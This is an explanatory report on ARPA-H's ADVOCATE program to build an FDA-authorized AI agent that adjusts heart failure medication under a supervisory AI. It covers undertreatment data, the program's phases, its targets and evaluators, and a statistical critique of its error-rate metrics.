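# ADVOCATE: the US program to build an FDA-authorized AI agent for heart failure care

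## Heart failure care and the origins of the program

ADVOCATE, short for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation, is a US government program to build an AI system that treats people with heart failure between their clinic visits. The system would talk with patients, read their medical records and adjust their treatment, including prescriptions. A second AI system would check the first one's decisions and block them or pass them to a clinician. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which sponsors the program, invited proposals in January 2026 and announced the winning teams on 9 September 2026. ARPA-H wants the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorize the patient-facing system as a medical device.

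ARPA-H says that heart patients are hospitalized needlessly and wait too long for dose changes because their care depends on in-person visits to specialists, who are scarce. Nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist, and patient registries show that few Americans with heart failure reach the recommended doses. But patients in these registries already see a doctor, so a shortage of specialist visits cannot fully explain the low doses.

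### Heart failure and ejection fraction

Heart failure is a chronic condition in which the heart cannot pump enough blood for the body's needs, or can do so only at raised pressure. Fluid collects in the lungs and legs, and the person becomes breathless and tired. Symptoms can be stable for a time and then worsen, often leading to a hospital stay. About 7.7 million Americans have heart failure, according to a statement by Atman Health, one of the companies ARPA-H selected for ADVOCATE, published in a cardiology trade magazine (Hodson, 2026).

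Doctors sort heart failure patients by ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle (the heart's main pumping chamber) pushes out with each beat. A healthy ventricle ejects somewhat more than half of the blood it holds. *Impact of Remote Titration Combined With Telemonitoring* describes the older scheme, taken from Canadian guidance, in which 40% or less is reduced, 50% or more is preserved, and values in between form a middle group. In heart failure with reduced ejection fraction, the muscle contracts too weakly, while in the preserved kind it contracts well enough but is often too stiff to fill properly.

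These boundaries changed in 2026. In June, an international consensus document moved away from strict cut-offs toward categories that allow for differences by sex, age and ethnicity, as Hodson (2026) reported in *Global Experts Update Heart Failure Definition*. In August, the European Society of Cardiology abolished the middle group, and in Europe a reduced ejection fraction now means anything below 50% (HCPLive, 2026). According to EMJ's *Updated Heart Failure Guidance*, the society did this because patients in the middle group resemble those with reduced ejection fraction in their disease and response to drugs. Software that doses by guideline has to keep up with such changes.

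The evidence for drugs is much stronger for reduced ejection fraction than for preserved ejection fraction. The *2022 AHA/ACC/HFSA Guideline for the Management of Heart Failure* (Heidenreich et al., 2022), issued by three US cardiology societies, recommends four classes of drug for reduced ejection fraction. For preserved ejection fraction, it gives one class a moderate recommendation and two others weak ones, according to a summary in McKnight's Senior Living. ARPA-H defines its target patients as people with heart failure, without specifying the type, but the dose-raising it wants to automate mostly applies to reduced ejection fraction, as do nearly all the figures on undertreatment.

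### Four drug classes and what limits them

Guideline-directed medical therapy is the combination of drug classes that guidelines recommend for heart failure. The American College of Cardiology's *ACC Expert Consensus for Treatment of HFrEF* (2024) names four core classes for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction (HFrEF). The starting conditions in the table come from *Optimization and Real-World Implementation of Guideline-Directed Medical Therapy in Heart Failure*, a 2026 clinical review.

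| Drug class | What it does | Harms that limit its use | Condition for starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angiotensin receptor–neprilysin inhibitor (ARNI), or the older ACE inhibitors and angiotensin receptor blockers (ARBs) | Blocks a hormone system that tightens blood vessels and retains salt; an ARNI also preserves hormones that relax vessels | Low blood pressure, raised potassium, kidney injury | Systolic blood pressure of at least 90–100 mm Hg; stable kidney function |
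| Beta-blocker | Shields the heart from adrenaline and slows it | Slow heart rate, low blood pressure | Stable patient without excess fluid |
| Mineralocorticoid receptor antagonist (MRA) | Blocks aldosterone, a hormone that retains salt and expels potassium | Raised potassium, kidney injury | Adequate kidney filtration; potassium no higher than 5.0 mmol/L |
| SGLT2 inhibitor | Makes the kidneys pass sugar and salt into the urine | Fluid loss; rarely, a dangerous build-up of acids called ketoacidosis | Stable patient, with or without type 2 diabetes |

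High potassium is the harm that most clearly calls for laboratory tests. Two of the four drug classes raise potassium, patients often feel nothing, and a high enough level can stop the heart. *Heart failure with reduced ejection fraction*, a review of the 2022 guideline, limits MRAs to patients with potassium below 5.0 and a kidney filtration rate above 30 (in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size), with careful monitoring at the start and every three to six months afterward. The 2026 review also allows a potassium of exactly 5.0. A clinician would hardly notice the difference, but a program needs a rule for whether a patient at exactly 5.0 qualifies.

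*Management of Heart Failure* (2023), a summary of the US guideline for family doctors, estimates that all four drug classes together reduce deaths from any cause by 73% compared with no treatment. The estimate combines the effects of separate drug trials because no trial has compared all four classes with none, so it is best read as a rough indication of the benefit's size.

### Why raising the dose takes months

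Titration means starting a drug at a low dose and raising it in steps while checking blood pressure and laboratory results. For example, patients usually start carvedilol, a common beta-blocker, at 3.125 mg twice a day. Reaching the usual target of 25 mg twice a day takes three doublings, at least two weeks apart. With the steps for an ARNI and an MRA, a patient may need around half a dozen increases, each with its own check. Patients generally take SGLT2 inhibitors at a single standard dose from the start.

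The American College of Cardiology's consensus document recommends completing all this within three months when feasible. It sets no fixed order, but its guidance shows how the steps depend on one another. Low doses of all four classes probably do more good than full doses of one or two. Clinicians should wait to start beta-blockers until the patient has shed excess fluid. ARNIs and SGLT2 inhibitors can reduce the need for diuretics, the "water pills" that many patients also take, so adding either may mean cutting back on the diuretic. MRAs and SGLT2 inhibitors lower blood pressure less than the other classes do, so they are easier to give to patients whose pressure is already low. A mild fall in kidney function is not necessarily a reason to stop a drug.

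A patient's eligibility for a higher dose can also change from month to month. In *Eligibility and GDMT up-titration success in heart failure*, a study of patients in ordinary care, 75% were eligible for a dose increase in their guideline-directed medical therapy (GDMT) both at the start and throughout the process, but the factor that limited treatment changed in a quarter of patients. A patient whose blood pressure ruled out an increase in March may be ready for one in June, so someone has to check again. Every few weeks, the patient needs a reading or a blood test, and someone has to interpret it, write a new prescription and call the patient. Clinics that schedule appointments several months apart do this badly.

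Mistakes are also dangerous. Rahul Deo, a physician and co-founder of Atman Health, told Hodson's magazine that one wrong adjustment can send a patient to the emergency department with high potassium, kidney injury or a disturbed heart rhythm. Deo has a product to sell, but the harms he listed match those in the table.

### How few patients reach target doses

The most widely quoted US figures come from CHAMP-HF, a registry that enrolled outpatients with an ejection fraction of 40% or less between December 2015 and October 2017. *Medical Therapy for Heart Failure With Reduced Ejection Fraction* (2018) covered 3,518 of them, from 150 primary care and cardiology practices. Among eligible patients, 27% had no prescription for an ACE inhibitor, ARB or ARNI, 33% had none for a beta-blocker and 67% had none for an MRA. Of the patients who took a beta-blocker, 28% were at the target dose, the dose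 that had worked in the large trials. The same was true of 17% of those on an ACE inhibitor or ARB and 14% of those on an ARNI. Fewer patients took an MRA, but 77% of those who did were at the target dose. Only 1% of patients eligible for all three classes were at target doses of all three.

The 1% figure describes a single point in time, but most of the other patients were not still working up to target doses. In *Titration of Medical Therapy for Heart Failure With Reduced Ejection Fraction*, Greene, Fonarow and colleagues (2019) followed 2,588 patients from the registry for a year and found that most had no change in these drugs or their doses. Between 6% and 10% of patients started a given class or moved to a higher dose, while 3% to 11% moved to a lower dose or stopped. Seventeen patients (0.7%) were at target doses of all three classes at both the beginning and the end of the year.

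The study has limitations, but they don't come close to explaining a figure below 1%. Greene and colleagues counted a change only if it moved the patient across a threshold, such as half the target dose, so they missed small increases. Almost half of the patients who stopped an ACE inhibitor or ARB, or had their dose reduced, were switching to an ARNI, which is an upgrade. The analysis also excluded 1,763 patients with insufficient follow-up or medication data, and three of the authors worked for Novartis, which sells the leading ARNI.

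Some of the low doses are justified, since guidelines ask for the target dose only "as tolerated". In CHAMP-HF, older patients and those with low blood pressure or poor kidney function got less treatment, and medical reasons were the most common grounds for reducing or stopping a drug. But fewer than 2% of patients had an absolute contraindication to one of the classes, according to *Guideline-directed medical therapy for HFrEF*, a review of the barriers to treatment. PACE-CME's *Striking underuse of therapies for HFrEF not explained by low blood pressure* (2019) reports that even among eligible patients with systolic pressure above 110, fewer than 10% received target doses of both a beta-blocker and an ACE inhibitor, ARB or ARNI. In the more recent *Heart failure evidence update 2026*, intolerance accounts for only 23% to 32% of doses below target, depending on the class, and most of the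 other patients were officially still having their doses increased.

The share of patients counted as well treated depends a good deal on the measure, though. The American College of Cardiology's *Optimal Medical Therapy and Outcomes in Chronic HFrEF* (2024) describes an analysis of the same registry that scored patients on their combination of drugs and doses and found 50% on optimal therapy. The 1% figure counts only patients taking the full trial dose of every drug at once, which many could not tolerate, so it does not show that doctors are failing the other 99%. The fairer reading is that about half of patients had clear room for improvement, and that hardly anyone's treatment changed over a year.

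CHAMP-HF also predates the use of SGLT2 inhibitors for heart failure, and prescribing has changed since. *Underutilization of Guideline-Directed Medical Therapy in Heart Failure With Reduced Ejection Fraction*, a study of 236 patients in rural Appalachia, found 92% on a beta-blocker and 89% on an ACE inhibitor, ARB or ARNI, far more than in CHAMP-HF. But only 39 patients were at the target dose of a beta-blocker, and only 24 were at the target dose of an ACE inhibitor, ARB or ARNI. Fifty patients took all four drug classes, and two took all four at full dose. The sample is small and comes from one region, but it suggests that doctors have become better at starting these drugs than at raising the doses, which takes repeated contact with patients.

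Practices vary widely in how often they have heart failure patients on at least half the target dose of the drug classes for which the patients are eligible. Greene and colleagues found a median of 37% across practices, with a range of 10% to 67%. Differences between patients may explain some of this variation, but its size suggests that how a clinic organizes follow-up also matters.

### Counties without a cardiologist

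ARPA-H's other main fact comes from a 2024 research letter in JACC, the American College of Cardiology's leading journal. Jeong Hwan Kim, Haider Warraich and colleagues studied all 3,143 US counties, using county-level estimates from the data company HealthLink Dimensions, among other sources. They found that 1,454 counties, or 46.3%, had no practicing cardiologist, according to the American College of Cardiology's *No Practicing Cardiologist in Nearly Half of US Counties* (2024). The share was 86.2% among rural counties. Residents of counties without a cardiologist faced an average round trip of 87.1 miles to the nearest one, compared with 16.3 miles elsewhere. They also had higher death rates from cardiovascular disease and lived a year less on average.

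Warraich, the letter's senior author, now manages ADVOCATE. In the American College of Cardiology's *Almost Half of US Counties Have No Cardiologists* (2024), Warraich suggested money for clinicians who practice in underserved areas and better use of telemedicine, but not AI.

A count of counties is a rough measure of access. Nearly half of counties have no cardiologist, but they are mostly small, and their 22 million residents make up about one in fifteen Americans. People also cross county lines for care, and a patient near a border may have a cardiologist ten miles away. The count can also understate the problem, because a county with a single cardiologist counts as served. Warraich spent several months of 2019 as the only cardiologist in Randolph County, North Carolina, which had more than 143,000 people, according to an article on the site of the Global Neurology Academy. That experience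 prompted the study, but Randolph County would have counted as served. The count also leaves out waiting times, insurance and the skill of local family doctors.

The county figures also cannot show that a lack of cardiologists causes the extra deaths. The same counties have lower incomes, more uninsured people, fewer primary care clinicians and worse access to healthy food, any of which could shorten lives.

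Seeing a cardiologist seems to improve drug treatment. In CHAMP-HF, 70.5% of patients in cardiology practices took a beta-blocker, compared with 42.3% in family and internal medicine, and Greene and colleagues found that patients at a stable target dose of a beta-blocker were the most likely to come from a cardiology practice. But nearly 30% of patients in cardiology practices still did not take this basic drug. Social and economic characteristics had no independent association with medication use or dose in the registry. An agent that brought remote counties up to the level of an ordinary cardiology clinic would improve care there, but most of the dosing problem would remain unless the agent did better than the ordinary clinic.

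Cost is another obstacle to heart failure care. The American College of Cardiology's consensus document devotes a point to the cost of heart failure drugs and to generics, assistance programs and insurers' prior authorizations. ARPA-H's web page for the program, *ADVOCATE*, however, describes the means of managing heart health as simple and inexpensive. An agent could help with the paperwork, but patients would still have to pay for their drugs.

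### ARPA-H and the solicitation

ARPA-H is an agency within the US Department of Health and Human Services. Congress created it in 2022 on the model of DARPA, the defense research agency, to pay for health projects too risky or too applied for the usual research grants. A program manager sets a goal, teams compete to reach it, and the agency can drop those that fall behind. ADVOCATE uses "Other Transaction" agreements, which are not subject to the ordinary rules for federal contracts and grants and give the agency more freedom to negotiate terms.

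ARPA-H's solicitation, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), sets the rules of the competition. It divides 39 months of work into a one-year base period and two optional extensions. The government alone decides whether a team continues, based on its technical progress against set milestones and the money available, so a team that wins an award has a firm place only for the first year.

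Unlike earlier medical chatbots, the program's AI is meant to be "agentic", which ARPA-H defined in the January announcement as acting independently toward goals set in advance, with minimal human oversight. A chatbot can tell a patient that a potassium result is high, but an agent could read the result in the record, lower a medication dose, order another test, and alert a nurse if the patient reported palpitations. Teams must start from existing foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models) rather than build new ones from scratch. These include large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. A doctor would "prescribe" the agent to a patient, and the health system would decide which actions it may take.

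The solicitation mentions both autonomous and semi-autonomous care, but ARPA-H prefers more autonomy because, given the shortage of clinicians, it expects more autonomous systems to have more impact. That reasoning holds for titration. If a clinician has to review every proposed step, the clinician's time still limits how many patients can have their medication adjusted. However, greater autonomy also increases the risk that ARPA-H has to control.

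ARPA-H published the solicitation on 13 January 2026 and held a briefing for prospective bidders ten days later. At that point, the patient-facing agent was meant to serve heart attack survivors as well as people with heart failure. The federal notice, reproduced in SamSearch's *Agentic AI-EnableD CardioVascular CAre TransfOrmation (ADVOCATE) Innovative Solutions Opening (ISO)* (2026), lists two amendments. The first, on 5 February, barred health systems that applied to test the agents from also applying to build them.

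The second, on 23 February, changed the program more. It narrowed the patient-facing agent to heart failure, as Apadula explained to prospective bidders in *ARPA-H's ADVOCATE Program*, written for EverGlade, a consultancy that helps organizations win federal awards. It also made a high degree of automation a primary criterion for judging both kinds of agent. Summaries of each team's approach were due four days later, and full proposals on 1 April. The narrower task is more manageable because it covers one disease with a well-established set of drugs. By September, ARPA-H was quoting a smaller savings estimate, for heart failure alone.

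The awards followed on 9 September, in an announcement whose headline called the program a world first. Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc are each to build a patient-facing agent, and Stanford University is to build the supervisory agent. Duke University and Kaiser Permanente, a large health system, are to test the agents with patients. Hughes (2026), in *ARPA-H to invest $62M to build agentic AI agent for heart care*, described the arrangement as a competition among the teams.

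ARPA-H puts the whole program at $62.7 million. It has committed up to $33.7 million of that, more than half, for the first year, before any team can be cut. The September announcement describes a four-year program, but Atman Health's statement from the same day gives the length as 39 months, as the solicitation does.

There has been little public news since. Daniel Yazdi, a cardiologist who leads clinical product work at Updoc, was due to present the company's approach at a research seminar on 23 October, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Agentic AI in Cardiovascular Care Delivery* (2026). As of early December, Warraich was still the program manager, and ARPA-H did not appear to have announced any changes to the teams or the budget.

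## How the program is organized and what it measures

ARPA-H divides ADVOCATE into three "technical areas": the patient-facing agents, the supervisory agent, and testing in health systems. Duke University and Kaiser Permanente, the two testers, also supply patient records and clinical advice during development. In the last phase, they run randomized trials of the agents still in the program.

### Why the testers may not build

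ARPA-H wants the patient-facing agent to take in text, speech, images and video from the patient, along with the medical record and readings from wearable devices, such as weight, blood pressure and heart rhythm. Some of its functions, above all changing prescriptions, make it a medical device in law, while others do not, such as nutrition advice, exercise therapy by video and help with finding the right clinic. In Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*, Warraich, the program manager, described the clinical part as the tasks a cardiologist could do over the phone, such as raising a dose. Warraich also said the program focuses on a single disease because the FDA cannot authorize an "AI doctor" but can authorize a technology that improves outcomes for patients with heart failure. ARPA-H told bidders in *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that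 these patients include those with reduced and those with preserved ejection fraction.

The supervisory agent has to work for any disease, so that hospitals could later use it to monitor other clinical AI. ARPA-H wants Stanford to train it separately from the patient-facing agents, partly because a supervisor trained on the same material might agree with them. The agency tests independence by requiring that an agent be able to pair with another team's agent without modification. Warraich told Fierce Healthcare that the supervisor would be harder to develop than the patient-facing agents.

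A health system cannot both build and test agents. The January solicitation barred health systems that applied as testers from submitting their own proposals to build an agent. The February amendment also bars them from joining a building team as subcontractors or partners, according to the notice copied by SamSearch. ARPA-H ties the rule to conflicts of interest. A hospital that stood to earn money from an agent would have a motive to design an easy trial, and the FDA, insurers and other hospitals will want to rely on the results.

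The separation is far from complete. Clinicians from a testing health system may advise a building team as independent consultants if they disclose it. The health systems also supply records for tuning the agents and doctors to try out early versions. They help develop the metrics and work with the builders to design the trials. ARPA-H does not expect health systems to share in the builders' revenue, but it lets them make their own agreements after the program ends.

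Much of this is unavoidable, because an agent that changes prescriptions has to connect to a hospital's ordering system, which requires the hospital's help. But by the time the trials begin, Duke and Kaiser Permanente will have spent two years helping to make the agents work. The rule removes the most obvious financial motive for bias, but they will still want the project to succeed.

### Thirty-nine months and two cuts

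Phase 1A lasts 12 months. If it began with the September awards, it ends in September 2027. By month three, the builders should have access to the health systems' records, and by month six, each should have a prototype that patients and clinicians can try on a few tasks. At month nine, an outside evaluator begins a two-month study in which the agents handle synthetic patients (invented cases with artificial records). ARPA-H expects the patient-facing agents to do no worse than cardiologists on treatment, reasoning and empathy by the end of the phase.

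ARPA-H then decides which teams continue, in the first down-selection. A good result in the study does not guarantee a place, because the agency also weighs technical progress and its budget. Three patient-facing agents are competing, so ARPA-H can drop one or two and continue the program. Stanford's supervisory agent has no competitor, so if it does badly, ARPA-H will have to choose between keeping a weak supervisor, finding a late replacement and going without one.

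The budget suggests that the agency expects to drop teams. If it spends the full $33.7 million committed for the first year, about $29 million of the $62.7 million total will remain for the other 27 months, which include the trials. Kaiser Permanente is to receive up to $16 million over three years, about a quarter of the program's budget.

Phase 1B lasts another 12 months and is meant to turn the surviving prototypes into finished products. By month 18, the teams should have held formal meetings with the FDA. The health systems start seeking ethics approval for their trials and work on studies under an Investigational Device Exemption, the FDA's permission to use an unauthorized device in a clinical study. At month 21, the evaluator begins a second two-month study, which compares the agents with practicing cardiologists.

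ARPA-H is inconsistent about who the patients in this second study will be. It lists simulated patients in its table of targets, "actual or simulated patients" in its timeline, and real users and patients in its description of the evaluator's work. A study using actors with scripts and invented medical records can show how well an agent asks questions and reasons about the answers, but it can't show whether the treatment worked.

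The second down-selection is at month 24. The builders of the patient-facing agents must also submit their authorization requests to the FDA by then, before the trials have produced any results.

Phase 2 covers the last 15 months of the program, ending around December 2029. Duke and Kaiser Permanente will run what ARPA-H calls scalability studies, which randomly assign patients to the agent or to usual care. The researchers will count hospitalizations, emergency and urgent care visits, cardiovascular deaths and serious adverse events. They will also collect cost data for insurers and assess how well the supervisory agent works as a monitor.

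Fifteen months is a tight schedule for the trials. The health systems have up to three months to start, which leaves about a year to recruit patients, treat them, follow them up and analyze the data. A patient who joins halfway through that year can contribute at most six months of follow-up. Such short follow-up limits the effects the trials can detect, particularly on deaths.

The agents may also differ between health systems and over time. Each health system adapts the agent to its own workflow and decides which high-risk decisions need a clinician's approval. The same agent could therefore raise doses by itself in one hospital and only suggest increases in another, and an average of their results would not accurately describe either one. ARPA-H also wants the developers to be able to update the agents remotely during the trials, in response to feedback from patients and clinicians. The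 trial results would then cover a series of versions, and few patients in the trial may have used the version sold afterward.

### Targets for the patient-facing agent

The targets come from the January solicitation. According to the list of changes reproduced by SamSearch, neither February amendment changed the metrics section, so the targets still applied when the teams bid. Individual contracts could differ in detail because ARPA-H asked each bidder to propose its own milestone schedule and kept the right to adjust it in negotiation.

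These are the main targets that ARPA-H set for the patient-facing agent:

| Measure | Phase 1A | Phase 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Non-inferior to cardiologists in diagnosis, treatment, empathy and reasoning | With synthetic data | With simulated patients |
| Appropriate actions (prescriptions, care navigation and others) | Above 85% | Above 95% |
| Appropriate triage | Above 85% | Above 95% |
| Serious error rate | Below 5% | Below 3% |
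| Interactions adapted to the patient's preferences | Above 90% | Above 95% |
| Share of a record's content kept in the summary | Above 80% | Above 85% |
| Errors the system corrects itself | Above 85% | Above 90% |
| Time to answer a query | Under 3 seconds | Under 1 second |
| Time to process a typical medical record | Under 2 seconds | Under 0.1 seconds |
| Computing cost per processed record | Under $0.50 | Under $0.05 |
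| Brands of record system supported | At least 1 | At least 2 |

The technical targets are the clearest. At five cents a record, an agent could process a patient's whole record every week for a year for $2.60. That is far less than the cost of a nurse's time, although the figure seems to leave out the supervisory agent and the staff who respond to alerts. The one-second limit for an answer makes sense for phone conversations, because patients will not put up with long silences. It matters little for titration, where the steps are two weeks apart and an agent could take an hour over each without harm.

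Several of the quality targets are too coarse. For example, the 95% target for triage, which means deciding who needs attention and how fast, counts alerting a nurse unnecessarily the same as reassuring someone who is about to collapse. If 4 of every 100 test cases were true emergencies, an agent that never raised an alarm would be right about the other 96 and exceed the target. The evaluator can prevent this by including plenty of emergencies or by scoring them separately, but ARPA-H's table requires neither.

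The summary target has a similar weakness. An agent may lose nearly 15% of a record's content and still pass. Leaving out a childhood vaccination would do no harm, but without last week's potassium result, the agent could raise a dose that it should have cut. The self-correction target is flawed because it divides the number of corrections by the number of errors, so a system that makes many trivial mistakes and fixes them scores better than one that makes a few and misses one.

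ARPA-H's table also does not give the denominators for inappropriate actions and serious errors, so it is unclear how the two targets relate. If ARPA-H counts both over the same set of cases, an agent that only just passed could act inappropriately in 5% of them and make a serious error in 3%, which means more than half of its inappropriate actions could be serious errors. ARPA-H probably did not intend this, and the two measures may well have different denominators.

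The test would also be easier to pass with many patients who have preserved ejection fraction than with mostly patients who have reduced ejection fraction, poor kidney function and low blood pressure. Patients with preserved ejection fraction have fewer drugs that need stepwise dose increases, so an agent has fewer chances to make a mistake. ARPA-H sets no separate targets for the two groups.

### "Non-inferior" by how much?

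A non-inferiority study must show that one option is not worse than another by more than a margin fixed in advance. The size of that margin largely determines how strict the test is, but ARPA-H's table does not specify one.

If expert reviewers judge 90% of cardiologists' treatment plans to be appropriate, a margin of 10 percentage points would require the agent to show that its own rate is at least 80%. It could then pass even if the results didn't rule out that its plans were inappropriate twice as often as the cardiologists'. A margin of 5 points would raise the requirement to 85%.

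The stricter margin requires a much larger study, because halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. If the agent is exactly as good as the cardiologists and the two see separate patients, then under the usual statistical conventions a 10-point margin requires about 140 cases in each group for an 80% chance of success, and a 5-point margin requires about 565. Having both handle the same cases would reduce these numbers.

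ARPA-H names four qualities, but it isn't clear whether an agent would pass if it matched cardiologists on empathy while falling short on treatment. The agency also doesn't specify which cardiologists will take part, and it refers in different places to cardiologists, cardiovascular specialists and human clinicians. A heart failure specialist with an hour for each case would set a higher standard than a general cardiologist working between appointments.

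### What a 3% error rate could mean

The target for serious errors bears most directly on safety, but it is the hardest to interpret. ARPA-H does not define a serious error or say whether the 3% refers to test cases, conversations, dose decisions or patients.

A patient who talks with the agent once a week for six months has 26 conversations. If each conversation carries an independent 3% risk of a serious error, the chance of at least one serious error over the six months is 1 − 0.97²⁶, or about 55%. If the 3% refers instead to the whole six months of treatment, the chance is 3%.

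The same calculation works for dose changes. A patient on the full combination of drugs needs about six dose changes. The table shows a patient's chance of at least one serious error in six months, depending on what ARPA-H counts.

| What the rate refers to | At 5% (Phase 1A limit) | At 3% (Phase 1B limit) |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 26 weekly conversations | 74% | 55% |
| Each of 6 dose changes | 26% | 17% |
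| The whole six months | 5% | 3% |

An agent whose risk is acceptable in the bottom row could have an alarming risk in the top row. Keeping the six-month risk at 3% with weekly conversations would require an error rate of about 0.12% per conversation, or one in 850.

The 55% figure assumes that errors are independent, which they probably won't be. An agent that misreads a patient's kidney function one week is likely to misread it again the next. Errors would then be concentrated in fewer patients, so the share of patients with at least one error would be lower than 55%, but those patients would receive the same bad treatment repeatedly.

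A serious error may not lead to harm. The supervisory agent may block it, a pharmacist may query it, or the patient may tolerate an excessive dose. ARPA-H does not specify whether it counts errors before or after the supervisor screens them. Serious errors in 3% of conversations might be tolerable if the supervisor then caught nearly all of them, but 3% after supervision would be far too many for a product meant to treat patients without a doctor's approval. ARPA-H also gives no comparable figure for cardiologists, who make serious errors too.

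The number of test cases matters as much as the definition, because a short test without serious errors is weak evidence of a low error rate. If an agent makes no serious errors in *n* cases, the 95% upper bound on its true error rate is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. An agent with that error rate would have a 5% chance of completing all *n* cases without a serious error. The bound is 9.5% for 30 cases and just under 3% for 100. The evaluator would therefore need about 100 cases without a serious error to be reasonably confident that an agent meets the Phase 1B target. It would need nearly 160 cases if the agent made one serious error, and nearly 210 if it made two.

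That standard is demanding even for a good agent. An agent with a true error rate of 1%, well below the limit, has only a 37% chance of completing 100 cases without a mistake. A larger study that allows some errors is fairer, but the number of cases needed rises quickly as the agent's true error rate approaches the limit. The evaluator would need roughly 1,600 cases to have an 80% chance of showing that an agent with a true error rate of 2% is below 3%.

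ARPA-H could instead ignore the uncertainty and check only whether the observed rate is below 3%. In a test of 100 cases, an agent would then pass with two or fewer serious errors. An agent with a true error rate of 5% would pass 12% of the time, and one with a true rate of 4% would pass 23% of the time. With several agents competing, the chance that at least one unsafe agent passes by luck is higher still.

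### The evaluator

ARPA-H has hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, a research center best known for defense and space work, as the program's evaluator. The agency did not open the role to bidders. Under ARPA-H's solicitation, the evaluator runs the studies at months 9 and 21, checks on the builders through virtual site visits and tests the agents on unusual cases to find their limits. It also refines the metrics with ARPA-H and the health systems. The laboratory's study plan could therefore specify the missing margin, the definition of a serious error and the denominator before the first test starts in about June 2027.

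The laboratory has no agent to sell, which makes it a better judge than the builders and probably than the health systems. But it works for an agency that wants the program to succeed, and that agency makes the final decision about each team. The laboratory's independence would be easier to trust if it published its definitions and pass marks before testing began. Otherwise, outsiders will not be able to tell whether it set them before or after seeing the results.

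The short timetable makes large studies harder to run. ARPA-H wants each study finished within two months because a delay for any team can hold up the entire program. If the second study used a 5-point margin and separate cases, each agent would need about 14 simulated consultations every working day, and the cardiologists would have to hold as many. That is possible with enough actors and doctors. A looser margin and a smaller study would be cheaper and quicker, but would also make it easier for a mediocre agent to pass.

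These choices will affect more than the down-selection, because ARPA-H intends the evaluator's data to meet the FDA's criteria so that builders can include them in their applications. In the September announcement, ARPA-H also lists clinical outcomes among what the laboratory will assess, although the solicitation assigns the trials to the health systems. It is unclear how much control the laboratory will have over the trials.

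### Duke's consortium and its rural partners

The Duke Clinical Research Institute (DCRI) leads the SYMPHONY consortium, with the American Heart Association as its main partner. The consortium includes five health systems: Duke Health, Ohio State University Health, Baylor Scott & White Health, Ochsner Health and MedStar-Georgetown. Its other members include rural clinics in several states, Amazon Web Services, North Carolina's health department and a MedStar center that studies how people use medical technology. Manesh Patel, the Duke cardiologist in charge, is also president of the American Heart Association.

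The consortium's main strength is the variety of its sites. They use two brands of electronic record, Epic and Oracle's Cerner, according to ARPA-H. Many hospitals couldn't use an agent that works with only one of these, and the Phase 1B targets require support for at least two brands. The five health systems also have large rural populations, so Duke's team has a better chance than the other testing team of showing whether an agent helps the patients ARPA-H describes as most cut off from specialists.

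Duke plans to use the heart association's registries as benchmarks. One of them, Get With The Guidelines, lets researchers compare an agent's patients with people in ordinary care elsewhere and check whether the trial's usual-care group looks typical. These comparisons can't replace randomization, because patients who agree to let an AI adjust their drugs may differ from registry patients in health, age or enthusiasm.

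DCRI has not announced a number of patients or a trial design. It says it is building a process that can evaluate several AI products, with early and continuous involvement from patients and clinicians. That is a reasonable plan for a program that has not yet chosen its agents, but it leaves the more representative of the two studies less defined. Patel said that AI in medicine had shown "great promise but little proof", and how much evidence the consortium adds will depend on details it has not yet settled.

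### Kaiser Permanente's trial

Kaiser Permanente's work in Northern California, led by the cardiologist Ankeet Bhatt, will have three stages. In the first, Kaiser Permanente will test the agents on its existing patient records. In the second, it will build those that suggest accurate treatment options into its clinics' routines, with oversight by cardiologists. The third is a pilot study followed by a randomized trial of about 2,500 patients in up to 21 medical centers. Half will receive care with the agent's help, and the rest will receive routine care with standard decision-making tools.

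All of these sites use Epic. ARPA-H adds that Kaiser Permanente will run the agents in shadow mode, on real cases but without letting the outputs affect care. This is an inexpensive way to find mistakes before they can hurt anyone, and it can cover far more cases than a study with actors. But when the agent and the doctor disagree, the patient receives the doctor's treatment, so nobody finds out how the agent's would have turned out.

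The number of serious errors in the trial would depend heavily on whether a 3% error rate is counted per conversation or per patient. About 1,250 patients, half the trial, would be assigned to the agent. If they talked with it weekly for six months, they would have 32,500 conversations, and a serious error in 3% of those would come to 975 errors. A serious error in the treatment of 3% of patients would affect about 38 people. Doctors in the trial would presumably notice the higher rate within weeks.

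Those doctors will be closely involved, which is the main limitation of the trial as a test of ADVOCATE's central idea. ARPA-H wants an agent that can change prescriptions autonomously, but Kaiser Permanente describes a system that helps patients and their physicians with treatment decisions. If a physician approves each change, the trial will show whether good advice leads to better prescribing, but not whether the agent is safe on its own or whether autonomy relieves the shortage of clinicians.

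This caution is reasonable. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fierce Healthcare that cardiovascular care by autonomous AI without clear physician oversight raises serious concerns about patient safety. It would also be reckless for a health system to let a new agent manage the care of 1,250 sick people unsupervised based on tests with invented patients. A sensible trial might start by requiring approval for every change, then relax that requirement as the evidence grows. Kaiser Permanente has not announced any such steps.

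According to Kaiser Permanente, half the patients in the trial "and their treating physicians" will receive the agent's help. If a physician treats patients in both groups, they may start raising doses faster for everyone, which would make the agent look less useful than it is. Assigning whole clinics to one group or the other avoids this problem but requires more patients for the same precision.

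Kaiser Permanente combines insurance, hospitals and doctors in one organization, and the investigators say this structure allows them to run so large a study in three years. But it is an unusual place to test a remedy for a shortage of specialists, because its patients already have a cardiology department, a laboratory and a pharmacy within the same system. An agent that orders a potassium test there can reliably get a result. In a county without a cardiologist, the nearest place to have blood drawn may be an hour's drive away, and the agent can't safely raise the dose until the patient makes the trip.

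## How the three patient-facing agents are built

An agent that adjusts heart failure drugs has to talk with the patient and choose a dose. Atman Health and UpDoc, two of the three companies building patient-facing agents, put written clinical rules between the large language model and the prescription instead of leaving both tasks to the model. Tempus AI, the third, has not said how its system chooses the dose.

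Tempus can receive up to $9.5 million (Tempus, 2026). UpDoc can receive up to $9.2 million over the full 39 months (Pennic, 2026), so it would presumably get much less if ARPA-H dropped it after the first year. Atman Health gave no figure when it announced its award. UpDoc (2026) said in its headline that Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA had joined the initiative, while the other two companies announced no outside partners.

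### Atman Health's rules engine

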